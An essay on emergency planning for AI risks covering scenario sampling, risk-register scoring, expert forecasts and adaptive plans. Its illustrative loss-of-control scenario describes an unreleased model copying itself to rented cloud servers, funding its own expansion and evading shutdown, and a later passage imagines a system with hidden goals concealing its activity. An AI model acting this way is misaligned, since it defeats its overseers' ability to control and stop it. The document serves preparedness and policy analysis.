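Mylius tried STPA on an imagined AI system working inside a company, and argues that it can find causes that less structured analysis may miss. He also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and identified defects that had contributed to past incidents. Finding those defects beforehand would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, which is encouraging, though such judgements are easier in hindsight. STPA also helps emergency planners consider how responders might cause harm, since shutting something down is also a control action.

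### Sampling scenarios systematically

A planner can write every scenario well and still choose a bad set. FEMA's National Planning Scenarios, which date from the mid-2000s, were meant to show American officials what the country should be able to do in an emergency. Mengesha and colleagues count 12 of the 15 as concerning terrorism. Officials derived a national list of required capabilities from the scenarios, so the list leaned towards terrorism too. If resources are scored by how many of the 15 scenarios call for them, bomb disposal scores well and flood-rescue boats hardly score at all, however common floods are. The set also stayed fixed, and went on shaping the list long after the threats had changed.

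To avoid this, Mengesha and colleagues choose the range of scenarios before looking for the stories. They take four classes of threat and divide each along three yes-or-no axes:

| Threat class | Three axes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do only a few hold the AI capability? Is the harm tangible? Has the AI begun to improve itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does anyone intend the outcome? Is the actor authorised to use AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
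| AI and biology | Does anyone intend the outcome? Is the actor authorised? Do only a few hold the capability? |
| AI and cyberattack | Does anyone intend the outcome? Do only a few hold the capability? Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three yes-or-no questions can be answered in eight combinations, and the researchers look for one scenario for each. When several scenarios fit a combination, they prefer the more severe. They aim for a varied set of scenarios rather than the most likely ones, because the likelihoods are deeply uncertain. If British planners had used this method for pandemics, and one of the questions had been whether the disease spreads without symptoms, half of their scenarios would have included such spread.

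Four classes of eight scenarios should make 32, but Mengesha and colleagues count 28 in their text and 29 in one figure caption, without explaining the shortfall. They took every scenario from published sources, so some combinations are most likely missing because nobody had published a scenario for them. Others may make little sense, such as an unauthorised seizure of power that no one intended although a person approved every step.

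The few missing scenarios matter because the method depends on making its choices in the open, and a reader cannot tell whether a missing combination was impossible or overlooked. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a better model on this point. It explains that the 2023 edition also began with 32 combinations. The Office tested each outcome against every other, discarded the incoherent combinations, which left 13, and had experts vote for the final five.

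Sampling does not remove judgement either. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that another team would draw the axes differently, and that unless someone weights the scenarios, their weights depend on how many of each kind the library contains. With about eight scenarios per class, cyberattacks count as much as loss of control. None of the axes covers speed, which seems a serious omission, because an emergency that unfolds in two hours needs different people from one that takes two months. Still, a critic can see the axes and argue about them, which was much harder with the American set.

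### The water scenario

The following scenario is a reasonable worst case for an AI-assisted attack. Every name, number and date in it is illustrative.

A water company supplies 800,000 people from five treatment works. A single contractor maintains the control software at three of these works, which serve 600,000 people, and at two neighbouring water companies. Four criminals who want a ransom use a commercial AI model to get into the contractor's network, and from there into the water company's. Without the model they would have needed specialists they could not afford. Nine days before the attack, the model's developer closes one of their accounts because of suspicious requests but tells nobody, and the criminals carry on with another.

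| Time | What happens | Who knows |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 3 a.m. | Operators lose control of three works and can no longer trust the readings, so they shut them down | The night shift, who suspect a software fault |
| Day 1, 9 a.m. | A ransom demand arrives; the company works out that its stored water will last about a day | The company, the police and the national cyber agency |
| Day 1, 6 p.m. | The contractor finds the intruders in both neighbouring companies, which disconnect and run their works by hand | The contractor and the neighbours |
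| Day 2 | Taps run dry, first on high ground and then for all 600,000 people | Everyone |
| Day 3 | Hospitals move patients, schools close, toilets stop flushing and fire crews bring their own water | Everyone |
| Day 4 | The developer connects the attack with the account it closed | The developer and the cyber agency, who now know that AI was involved |
| Day 6 | Engineers run one works by hand, and 200,000 people have water that they must boil | Everyone |
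| Day 12 | All three works are running again | Everyone |
| Day 15 | Tests show that the water is safe without boiling | Everyone |

Officials have one day between the shutdown and the taps running dry to fill hospital tanks, warn care homes and order tankers. At 10 litres a day each, 600,000 people need 6 million litres a day, or 300 20,000-litre tanker loads. If a tanker manages five trips a day, the region needs 60 of them. The neighbouring companies would normally lend some, but on the first evening they are busy with their own emergency.

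The UK government warns that an outage affecting hundreds of thousands of customers, or lasting for weeks, could overwhelm the standard response, and that officials might have to consider moving people to areas with water. Most residents would probably stay through a twelve-day outage, but a six-week version of the scenario would be mainly a housing emergency.

The crisis ends when the repairs are done, whether or not the police find the criminals. Paying the ransom would not help much, because the company could not trust its control systems until engineers had rebuilt them from clean copies.

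Changing one answer on the axes produces a neighbouring scenario. Suppose there are no criminals, and the contractor's maintenance AI, which is fully authorised to install updates, installs a faulty one at the three works. Residents need just as many tankers, but the contractor knows the cause within an hour, the police have no one to look for, and the developer has no suspicious account in its records. A plan that treated the shutdown as an emergency only after a ransom demand would fail here.

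### The loss-of-control scenario

Mengesha and colleagues give a one-sentence scenario in which an unreleased frontier model copies itself to rented cloud computers. They use it to ask who would detect the copy, which agency would be responsible, whom officials should consult and what legal powers they could use to stop it. The longer version below is entirely illustrative.

An AI developer is testing a new model internally on long programming tasks, with little supervision. One Friday night, a copy of the model starts running on ten computers rented from a cloud company. Nobody at the developer opened the account. The copy earns money from small programming jobs it finds online and spends it on more computers, doubling their number every three days.

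| Time | What happens | Computers running the model | Who knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 (Friday) | The copy starts running | 10 | Nobody |
| Day 4 | A security engineer notices a large, unexplained transfer in the weekend's records | 20 | One engineer |
| Day 5 | The developer confirms that a copy has left and stops its own work with the model | About 25 | The developer's managers and lawyers |
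| Day 6 | The developer telephones the government and the first cloud company | About 32 | Officials and the first cloud company |
| Day 7 | The first cloud company closes the account; investigators find copies at two others | 40, then 20 | All three cloud companies |
| Day 10 | The second cloud company cannot tell which customers' computers run the model, so it switches off a whole data centre | 40, then 20 | The public |
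| Day 16 | Diplomats reach the right official in the third company's country, and the company removes the last known copies | 80, then none known | The public |
| Day 76 | After 60 days without a trace, the government declares the emergency over | None known | The public |

Most of the damage in these 16 days comes from the response, and the model itself injures nobody. On day 7 the developer suspends its public models too, because it cannot rule out the same fault in them, and an ambulance service that uses one to sort emergency calls goes back to paper. The data centre that closes on day 10 also runs the appointment systems of nine hospitals.

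Nobody can say how much time responders have, because it runs out when a copy reaches computers whose owners cannot or will not switch them off, which could happen on day 3 or never. Five days pass before anyone outside the developer hears of the problem, and the number of affected computers more than triples in that time. Removing half of them every three days, as the responders do on days 7 and 10, only offsets the growth, because the number doubles over the same period.

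Besides the developer's security staff, the cloud company's billing department might notice early, since it has a new customer whose bill keeps doubling.

The four questions of STPA show how closing an account, which looks like the simplest action in the story, can go wrong:

- The third company does not act for nine days.
- The second company acts on far more computers than it needs to.
- The first company might close its account before investigators have copied the records that show where else the model went.
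- The second might keep its data centre off for days after the last copy there has gone.

Officials have to decide when the scenario ends, because a saved copy that is not running leaves no trace in a billing system. They can only choose how long to watch before they stand people down. Sixty days is a guess, and a cautious government might double it.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three degrees of loss of control (deviation, bounded and strict). It plots 12 scenarios from the literature, using economic damage as a stand-in for severity. By that measure this scenario is fairly mild, since most of the damage is lost working days. The same events could be much more serious if the third company never answered, and planners would be wise to write that version as well.

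### Five possible worlds

The British government already has official AI scenarios of a different kind. *AI Scenarios 2030* describes five versions of the world in 2030 but does not estimate how likely any of them is. It builds them from six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and who can use it, whether it is secure, how widely people adopt it, how many jobs it replaces and how far countries cooperate.

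In *Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier*, AI progress slows. In *Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy*, AI comes to match most people at most mental tasks, and the two scenarios differ largely in whether people still work alongside it. In *Take-Off*, AI outperforms experts at almost everything and has hidden goals that its developers never intended.

Dangerous events appear in these scenarios only as background. In *Open Frontier*, systems that have escaped their operators' control cause service outages, gather resources and evade shutdown. In *Take-Off*, a leaked memo suggests that the leading system tried to copy itself to an outside server. The text doesn't specify when these events happen, which regions lose essential services or what officials must decide by a deadline. The Government Office for Science deliberately left out such details, along with any action by the British government,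 because it wanted a common baseline for every department. It asks policy teams to write their own more specific stories and stress tests.

An emergency planner can therefore place the same emergency in several worlds and see what changes. In *Slow Burn*, defences mostly keep up with attackers and AI helps firms find and fix faults in their software, so the contractor in the water scenario might well have closed the gap before the criminals found it. In *Open Frontier*, models that anyone can download are nearly as good as the best commercial ones. The criminals could run one on their own computers, so no developer would have a record of their requests and the clue on day 4 would never arrive. Any plan that relies on developers' records needs a second source of warning.

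The loss-of-control scenario changes more. In *Augmented Growth*, many workers can no longer do their jobs well without AI, so suspending the developer's public models would disrupt far more work, and managers would hesitate longer. In *Take-Off*, the security engineer probably sees nothing on Monday morning. The system hides what it is doing, past incidents have looked isolated, and the fixes have appeared to work. Planners for that world would need another way to detect that a copy of the system has escaped, and would need to decide in advance who may order a shutdown on weak evidence.

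## Estimating likelihood and impact without a historical record

Once planners have written their scenarios, they must decide how much attention each one deserves. Most governments score each risk for likelihood and impact, which works well when officials have past events to count. Very few such events have involved AI, so scores for AI risks have to rest largely on judgement.

Britain's method is useful to follow because its scales are public. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) came out on 14 July and covers 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios.

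### How the British register scores a risk

Officials give every risk a score from 1 to 5 for likelihood and another for impact.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2 per cent | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2 to 1 per cent | Limited |
| 3 | 1 to 5 per cent | Moderate |
| 4 | 5 to 25 per cent | Significant |
| 5 | Over 25 per cent | Catastrophic |

Likelihood means the chance that the reasonable worst case happens within a fixed period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two for malicious acts, because the UK government considers that malicious threats change much more quickly. The different periods make scores harder to compare. If a region has a 2.5 per cent chance each year of losing its water to an accident, and the same chance of losing it to an attack, the accident scores 4 because its chance over five years is 12 per cent, while the attack scores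 3 because its chance over two years is just under 5 per cent.

Impact covers seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, essential services, the economy, people's behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. The score depends mainly on the most severe consequences, so a power cut that killed very few people could still rank as catastrophic because of its effects on hospitals and water pumps.

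Each risk on the register belongs to a lead department, the one that deals with the subject from day to day. Its officials score the risk, and the expert panels then review the scores, as the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) explains. The department must also make sure that response and recovery plans exist. For the 2023 edition of the register, the Cabinet Office drew on hundreds of experts and 25,000 pieces of data.

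The method can be used for an event that nobody has witnessed, if the event left traces. Willis and colleagues put the annual probability of a volcanic supereruption at 6.7 × 10⁻⁵. The chance of five years without one is therefore 0.999933⁵, or about 0.9997, which leaves roughly a 0.03 per cent chance of at least one eruption. This is well inside the lowest band, and the score would still be 1 even if the true figure were five times higher.

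The lowest likelihood band has no lower limit, so an asteroid strike that devastates the whole planet would get the same score as a supereruption, although it is about 670 times less likely on RAND's figures. Some writers on catastrophic risk have reported that the British assessment excludes anything with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. The 2026 guide contains no such rule, though the classified assessment might. That cutoff, equivalent to 0.005 per cent over five years, would easily include the supereruption but exclude the planet-wide asteroid strike, which is 100 times too unlikely. The cutoff would not help with AI, because nobody can say whether a loss of control is more or less likely than that.

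The top impact level has no upper limit either. In the 2023 edition it began at 1,000 deaths, so a disaster that killed 1,000 people would have received the same score as COVID-19, which killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. This matters a great deal when comparing a bad disaster with a global catastrophe, but hardly matters to most planners, since either event would overwhelm them.

Scoring risks one at a time also hides their combined likelihood. Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance*, criticise New Zealand's government for concentrating on familiar local hazards, and point out that global catastrophes are individually unlikely in any year but probable as a group over decades. Suppose ten independent hazards each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a year. Each has a 0.5 per cent chance over five years and gets a low score of 2, but the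 chance that at least one happens is about 5 per cent over five years and 26 per cent over 30.

### Scoring the water scenario

The water scenario belongs under the register's new entry for cyberattacks on water infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes the attack in that entry, in which an attacker gets into a water company's control systems and plants destructive software, and staff can no longer see or control what the equipment is doing. Recovery could take several months, compared with 15 days in the water scenario. Officials put the likelihood at 5 to 25 per cent and the impact at moderate, which means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

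A planner could borrow that score, but the result would depend on the cause of the shutdown. In the version without criminals, the contractor's maintenance AI installs a faulty update, so the shutdown is an accident and belongs under the register's older entry for water infrastructure failure. Officials raised that entry's impact to catastrophic in 2026, after further analysis found much larger effects on essential services than they had expected. The two entries presumably assume outages of different sizes, so anyone planning for tankers should look at both and prepare for the larger outage.

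AI makes the likelihood of an attack harder to estimate, because past attackers needed more skill than the criminals in the scenario have. For illustration, suppose 20 groups want to extort money from a water company, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of succeeding within two years. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent, which scores 4. If AI triples the number of capable groups to 60 and doubles each one's chance of success, the overall chance rises to 45 per cent and the score to 5. If the water companies also use AI, and each group's chance falls to 1 in 400, the overall chance is 14 per cent and the score returns to 4.

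The likelihood bands are wide enough that even a large error may not change the score. For example, estimates of 10 and 14 per cent lead to the same one. But not knowing whether AI helps attackers more than defenders could put an estimate in the wrong band. Police and cyber agencies could reduce that uncertainty by counting how many attackers they catch using AI and how often those attacks work, which would be a better use of their time than arguing over the final percentage.

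Verbal labels for probability can also mislead. Infosecurity Magazine calls the 5 to 25 per cent band "highly unlikely", whereas the government's guide labels the same band "High" when it applies to a pandemic. Both descriptions make sense, because a one in ten chance within five years is very high for a national disaster, but the disaster will probably not happen in that time. A local official who hears only the labels could reasonably prepare heavily for a "High" risk and ignore a "highly unlikely" one, even though both are in the same band.

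### Scoring the loss-of-control scenario

With the loss-of-control scenario, officials would get stuck much earlier, when choosing a period. Nobody intended the model to copy itself, so the event looks like an accident, which would give it a period of five years. But the two-year period is used because some threats change quickly, and that applies at least as well to AI models.

The historical record is little help in estimating likelihood. Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems able to act on their own have existed for three years without a catastrophic loss of control. If the annual probability of such a loss were *p*, the chance of three years without one would be (1 − *p*)³, which is below 5 per cent only if *p* is above 63 per cent. By the usual statistical standard, three years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only annual probabilities above 63 per cent. Even fifty such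 years would be consistent with an annual probability of nearly 6 per cent, or about 26 per cent over five years, which is enough for the top band. The calculation also assumes that the danger stays the same each year, but it changes as developers release more capable models.

The impact rating depends on which version of the scenario officials assess. The mild version might rank as limited or moderate, while the one in which the third cloud company never answers could be catastrophic. The register uses the reasonable worst case, which excludes highly unlikely extremes. But officials lack the probabilities they need to judge which extremes are highly unlikely.

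Assessors who enter a 1 for likelihood by default are claiming to be at least 99.8 per cent sure that the event will not happen within five years, and nobody has the evidence to support that claim.

### AI as a chronic risk

The UK Government currently deals with this problem by keeping AI out of the matrix and treating it as a chronic risk. Its July 2025 *Chronic risks analysis* covers 26 such risks under seven themes, including technology, the environment and biosecurity. These risks are widespread and continuous, so it is a mistake to ask how likely they are to occur in the next five years. AI is already affecting jobs, fraud and public trust, and its effects have no single start date.

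The register still reflects chronic risks through the acute risks they worsen. AI, for example, worsens cyberattacks. The UK Government gives the example of climate change, which makes severe weather more frequent and more damaging.

The 2026 update added seven risks, including cyberattacks on water and data infrastructure, accidental disruption to data infrastructure, interference in democracy, and digital resilience failure (Defence Online, 2026). The last draws on the July 2024 outage, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of computers around the world. This category is probably the best existing fit for an accident caused by a widely used AI system, since the CrowdStrike failure also came from trusted software. Infosecurity Magazine reports a likelihood for digital outages of 1 per cent to over 25 per cent and an impact of moderate to catastrophic,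 which covers three of the five bands on each scale. The ranges for an AI accident should probably be at least as wide.

Loss of control is not among the additions. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include it. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the government kept all its risks under review, that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the technology department's own AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He did not promise to add them to the national register.

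So somebody in government is looking at the problem. But the people who would look after the public in an emergency, including England's 38 local partnerships of emergency services, councils and health providers, work from the national assessment. If loss of control appears only in a department's own register, the ambulance service in the scenario has no official reason to practise going back to paper. The classified national assessment may contain an entry on loss of control, since the government says it leaves some highly sensitive subjects out of the public version.

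The arguments for labeling AI a chronic risk are that a made-up score would give false reassurance or cause false alarm, and that AI's slower effects deserve attention too. Neither point explains why AI can't also have an acute entry. The register treats climate change as a chronic risk but has separate entries for floods and heatwaves, and it treats antimicrobial resistance as chronic but also covers outbreaks of infectious disease.

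Lack of precedent is not a good reason to leave out loss of control either. The register already scores a pandemic from an unknown pathogen and includes a nuclear miscalculation between other countries. In both cases, officials had to rely on related events and expert advice.

Boyd and Wilson list the spread of AI among 14 chronic stresses on the world, and the harms they attribute to it include sudden failures of connected electricity, transport and finance systems. Like Kasirzadeh, they think long-term stresses weaken a system until a trigger causes a crisis. On this view, AI is both a chronic stress and an acute trigger, so a government needs an entry for each.

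### Asking experts

If the historical record is too short, officials can ask experts. Two large exercises of this kind used very different methods and got very different answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 and published the results in 2023. The participants were 80 experts on various catastrophic risks and 89 *superforecasters*, people with an unusually accurate record in earlier forecasting contests. Over several months they forecast individually, then debated their forecasts in teams and explained their reasons, with rewards for persuading others.

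The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, the figures were about 12 and 2 per cent. Months of argument did very little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

It is hard to know which group to believe. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a year or so, which is little evidence of their skill at forecasting over a century. The experts know more about AI, but people who think a technology is dangerous are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers. Both groups also finished forecasting before ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

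*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a *Delphi* method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew about. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each of the 24 risks.

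The experts did this for two five-year scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they take sensible, cost-effective steps. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks that the experts considered most severe.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95 per cent interval for the average |
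|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5 per cent | 16.9 to 26.4 |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0 per cent | 15.1 to 27.5 |
| Concentration of power | 18.0 per cent | 12.1 to 24.8 |
| Competition between developers | 16.6 per cent | 12.0 to 21.6 |
| False information | 12.8 per cent | 8.9 to 18.1 |

Pragmatic steps brought the figure down to 12 per cent for dangerous capabilities and for cyberattacks and weapons, and to 7 per cent for competition. It fell by 8 percentage points to 9 per cent for AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, the risk closest to the loss-of-control scenario. The figure did not fall below 5 per cent for any of the 24 risks.

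The intervals describe uncertainty about the panel's average, and individual experts were much further apart. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, especially where no past cases exist to anchor an estimate, as with misaligned AI and dangerous capabilities. On vulnerability, the panel usually agreed at the extremes, for instance that the public is highly exposed.

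These numbers look alarmingly high beside the tournament's, in large part because the Delphi study defined catastrophe more broadly. A catastrophe in that study could be more than a million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion, a continent-wide infrastructure failure or the global collapse of democracy, while the tournament required about 800 million deaths. The next table puts both sets of estimates on the British scale for likelihood, treating the forecasts to 2030 as roughly comparable with a five-year period.

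| Who | What | By 2030 | British score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | AI kills a tenth of humanity | 0.01 per cent | 1 |
| Experts in the tournament | AI kills a tenth of humanity | 0.35 per cent | 2 |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5 per cent | 4 |

An official could therefore justify a score of 1, 2 or 4, depending on which experts and definition they used. The Delphi results wouldn't help much with ranking either. With pragmatic steps in place, the averages for all 24 risks lie between 5 and 12 per cent, so all would score 4 for likelihood, the same as the next pandemic.

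The Delphi figures are probably biased upward. Some experts nominated themselves, and all rated only the risks in their own areas, which may worry them more than they worry other people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. The scale also has a gap. A "severe" loss ends at $10 billion and a "catastrophic" one begins at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither category. And because the study described "pragmatic" steps only briefly, two experts who gave the same answer may have been imagining different policies.

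Combining the results into a single probability would also be a mistake, because the risks overlap heavily. A single AI-assisted attack on a power grid, for example, could count under several headings. Eighteen of the risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual, and treating them as independent would give about an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability and warn against inferring one.

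The Delphi panel's written reasons are probably more useful to a planner than the percentages, because they describe conditions that would have to change. One is that the companies best placed to reduce a risk lose business if they slow down. A planner can act on that without knowing whether the right figure is 2 per cent or 20.

### Whether to use numbers at all

Some researchers think that estimates like these do more harm than good. In 2020 Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed methods for putting probabilities on existential hazards, from expert surveys to mathematical models. They found no single best method, but they criticized researchers more sharply for repeating numbers from badly executed studies when better ways of producing them existed. Repeated citation can make one person's guess look like a research finding.

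In a 2021 report on extreme risks, a House of Lords committee found the government's risk assessment process too secretive and poor at dealing with unlikely events of very high impact. The 2026 register partly addresses the complaint about secrecy, since the government now publishes by default, and the chronic risks analysis extends further into the future than the register can. But the matrix still gives a very unlikely catastrophe a low likelihood score and a capped impact score.

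Willis and colleagues explained in their assessment why they did not focus on probabilities, which they gave only where the evidence allowed, as with eruptions and asteroids. They found that the likelihood of an AI catastrophe depends on what people decide about the safety and use of AI. An estimate could therefore go out of date with the next law or product, which helps explain their choice. Estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war have the same problem.

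One alternative to the usual matrix is a chart of how far the harm would spread against how good the evidence is. It plots AI's effects on existing risks separately from a misaligned general AI, a distinction that the British "chronic" label blurs. But the chart doesn't show what a minister should fund first. The accompanying advice to governments is to develop plans when adequate evidence supports the assessment, and to adapt their planning where the uncertainty cannot be resolved. A cautious official could easily follow only the first part and never make a plan for AI.

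Rough numbers are useful because they can correct mistakes that the matrix encourages. Suppose a supereruption would kill one in ten people in Britain, or about 7 million. With RAND's probability, the expected number of deaths over two years is about 940. A cyberattack on water that has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would kill 200 people has an expected toll of 20. The attack scores much higher on likelihood, but the eruption's expected toll is nearly 50 times larger. Even if the probability of an eruption were ten times too high, its expected toll would still be larger than the attack's.

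AI is harder because the estimates differ by much more than a factor of ten. In the tournament, the experts' probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was 35 times the superforecasters', so any calculation based on that probability would vary by the same factor.

Seth Baum, who directs GCRI, replied to Beard, Rowe and Fox in the same year. He observed that easier methods tend to give worse results. He also argued that only some decisions need a probability, and that analysts should put in the effort to get a good estimate when a real decision depends on it. An up-to-date list of emergency contacts at cloud companies costs almost nothing and is worth having whether the chance of a loss of control is 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent. Manual controls at every water works would cost a great deal more, so before paying for them a government would want to know, at least roughly, whether the chance of an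 attack is nearer to 1 per cent or 40 per cent.

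## Planning when likelihoods cannot be estimated

A government may never learn whether the chance of an attack on its water system is closer to 1 per cent or 40 per cent, but it still has to decide which protections to buy. Researchers call the methods for such cases *decision making under deep uncertainty*. A planner tests each option against many possible futures, without estimating how likely each future is, to find out where the option fails. The planner then prefers options that work across a wide range of futures and decides in advance which signs should lead to a change of plan.

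### Testing options against many futures

The best-known of these methods, Robust Decision Making, came out of RAND in the early 1990s. Lempert and Popper, two of its inventors, recall that they were working separately on climate change and on eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. Their colleague Steve Bankes was trying to work out how imperfect computer models could still help people make decisions. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) proposed that planners ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring.

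A robust option does reasonably well compared with the alternatives whatever happens, even if it is not the best in any one future. Suppose the region in the water scenario wants to supply at least 500,000 of the 600,000 people who lose their water. It considers three plans: buying 60 tankers, agreeing to borrow 60 from the neighbouring water companies, or buying 20 and training crews to run two of the three works by hand. The table shows how many people each plan would supply in four futures. All the figures are illustrative.

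| Future | Buy 60 tankers | Borrow 60 tankers | Buy 20, run two works by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tankers make five trips a day | 600,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Blocked roads cut this to three trips | 360,000 | 360,000 | 520,000 |
| The attack also hits the neighbours | 600,000 | 0 | 600,000 |
| The attack damages the pumps, so nobody can run the works by hand | 600,000 | 600,000 | 200,000 |

Borrowing tankers fails in two futures, and each of the other plans fails in one. Knowing why each plan fails helps the planner combine them. Running the works by hand fails only if the pumps are damaged, and a borrowing agreement costs very little. With 20 tankers of its own, 40 borrowed ones and trained crews, the region meets its target in all four futures.

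The planner then looks for a future in which the new plan fails, and finds one where the attack damages the pumps and also hits the neighbours. The region would have only its own 20 tankers, enough for 200,000 people. Officials have to judge whether that combination is plausible enough to justify buying more tankers, which is a much narrower question than how likely an attack is. The combination is quite plausible here, because the same contractor maintains the software at all three companies.

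Analysts normally simulate hundreds of futures or more on a computer, then use an algorithm to find the conditions the failures share. Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, used the method to choose a mix of munitions and found one strategy that was robust over a wide range of futures. The method is harder to apply to AI because analysts have few models that could calculate the outcomes. Without a model, people have to judge how each plan would fare, as in the AI pilot described below.

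### Plans that change at agreed points

A plan that is robust across the futures its planners considered can still fail in one they did not. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel et al., 2013) therefore recommends committing only to short-term actions and preparing the later ones in advance. Each action has a *tipping point*, the conditions under which it no longer meets the plan's objectives. Planners decide what information to monitor (*signposts*) and what value of each signpost will prompt the next action (*triggers*).

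Haasnoot and colleagues draw the choices as a metro map, with actions as lines and tipping points as stations where planners can change lines. In their example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Two of the four actions would then work for a century in every scenario. The third works for only about five years before planners need to switch again, and the fourth works in all scenarios but one. Planners need only a rough date for each tipping point, such as between 40 and 60 years from now.

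Under Thames Estuary 2100, the plan for protecting London from the tide, walls keep out ordinary high tides and the Thames Barrier, a line of gates across the river in east London, closes against storm tides. Planners expected the sea to rise by 90 centimetres by 2100 but made sure the plan could cope with a rise of up to 2.7 metres, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016). Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives three trigger levels. Two of them use the extreme water level, the level the river has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching in any year.

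- *The barrier closes 50 times a year on average.* Builders raise the walls upstream by half a metre, and later by another half. The barrier's operators then let higher tides through, so the gates close less often.
- *The extreme water level at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, passes 5.24 metres.* Builders raise the defences downstream of the barrier by 0.3 or 0.6 metres, depending on the place.
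- *The extreme water level at the barrier passes 6.5 metres.* London needs an improved barrier or a new one, and builders raise the downstream defences by another 1 to 1.5 metres.

Planners work backwards from the date when they expect the water to reach the level, because builders have to finish each job before then. They expect the present barrier to stop giving enough protection around 2070, but design and construction take so long that the government has to choose a replacement by 2040. *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains that the Environment Agency's 2023 review brought that decision forward by ten years. The review also brought the deadline for the upstream walls forward by 15 years, to 2050, but left the heights the same. If the sea rises faster than expected, the planners only have to change the dates.

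The closure trigger is an average, so one bad winter does not set it off. *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, in Insurance Business, reports that the barrier closed 50 times in 2013–14 alone and cites *Financial Times* reporting that closures may reach 50 every year by 2035. If so, the barrier would reach its limit 15 years before the upstream walls are due, and the planners would have to move the deadline again.

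Keeping options open also costs money. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that until the government chooses, planners need rights to the land for every option, in an area where land is in great demand. There is also limited evidence that adaptive plans work better than others. Haasnoot and colleagues quote an older warning that nobody can prove the worth of a planning method in the short term, or by following a single plan with no other to compare it with.

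### Triggers for AI

The Thames plan depends on a hazard that changes slowly and that engineers can measure. Suppose that a country's engineers can cope with four AI-assisted attacks on utilities a year, and that training enough people to cope with more takes two years. If attacks double every two years, training has to start when there are two a year. If they double every six months, it has to start when there is one every four years, probably before anyone has noticed a trend. For a threat that grows this quickly, officials need an earlier signpost, such as AI models' scores on hacking tests, or they should start training without waiting for a trigger.

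AI developers already use triggers based on such tests. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define capability levels at which they must add safeguards. These triggers are internal to each company and cover one type of hazard at a time. They include no clear response to a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, which is roughly what happens in the loss-of-control scenario.

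Mengesha proposes a public register in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for a shared set of scenarios. Each organization would state what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. In the loss-of-control scenario, the second cloud company might have discovered while writing its plan that it could not tell which customers' computers were running the model.

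Companies have reasons to resist written triggers, which limit their freedom to decide later and can cause false alarms that make people trust the system less. They can also weaken their promises. Mengesha and colleagues note that the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by its rivals. A public trigger, such as the number of attacks confirmed by police, would at least stay the same when a company changed its policy.

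### From scenarios to response capabilities

*Capability-based planning* applies the same reasoning to emergencies. Officials work through a varied set of scenarios and list what the government would need to be able to do in each. They then prioritize the capabilities that matter across many scenarios or that protect cheaply against the worst ones. In the water scenario, someone has to deliver drinking water without the mains, run a treatment works by hand and bring three companies together on the first evening. The region would also need to deliver drinking water this way after a flood or an earthquake, so that capability is worth preparing even if no criminals ever attack.

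American defence planners used the method before the Department of Homeland Security adopted it for civil emergencies. In September 2007 the department published its Target Capabilities List as a companion to national guidelines on preparedness. The list was derived from the National Planning Scenarios, which focused heavily on terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues cite the work of writing it, which was a large job, as evidence that a government can write a similar list for AI.

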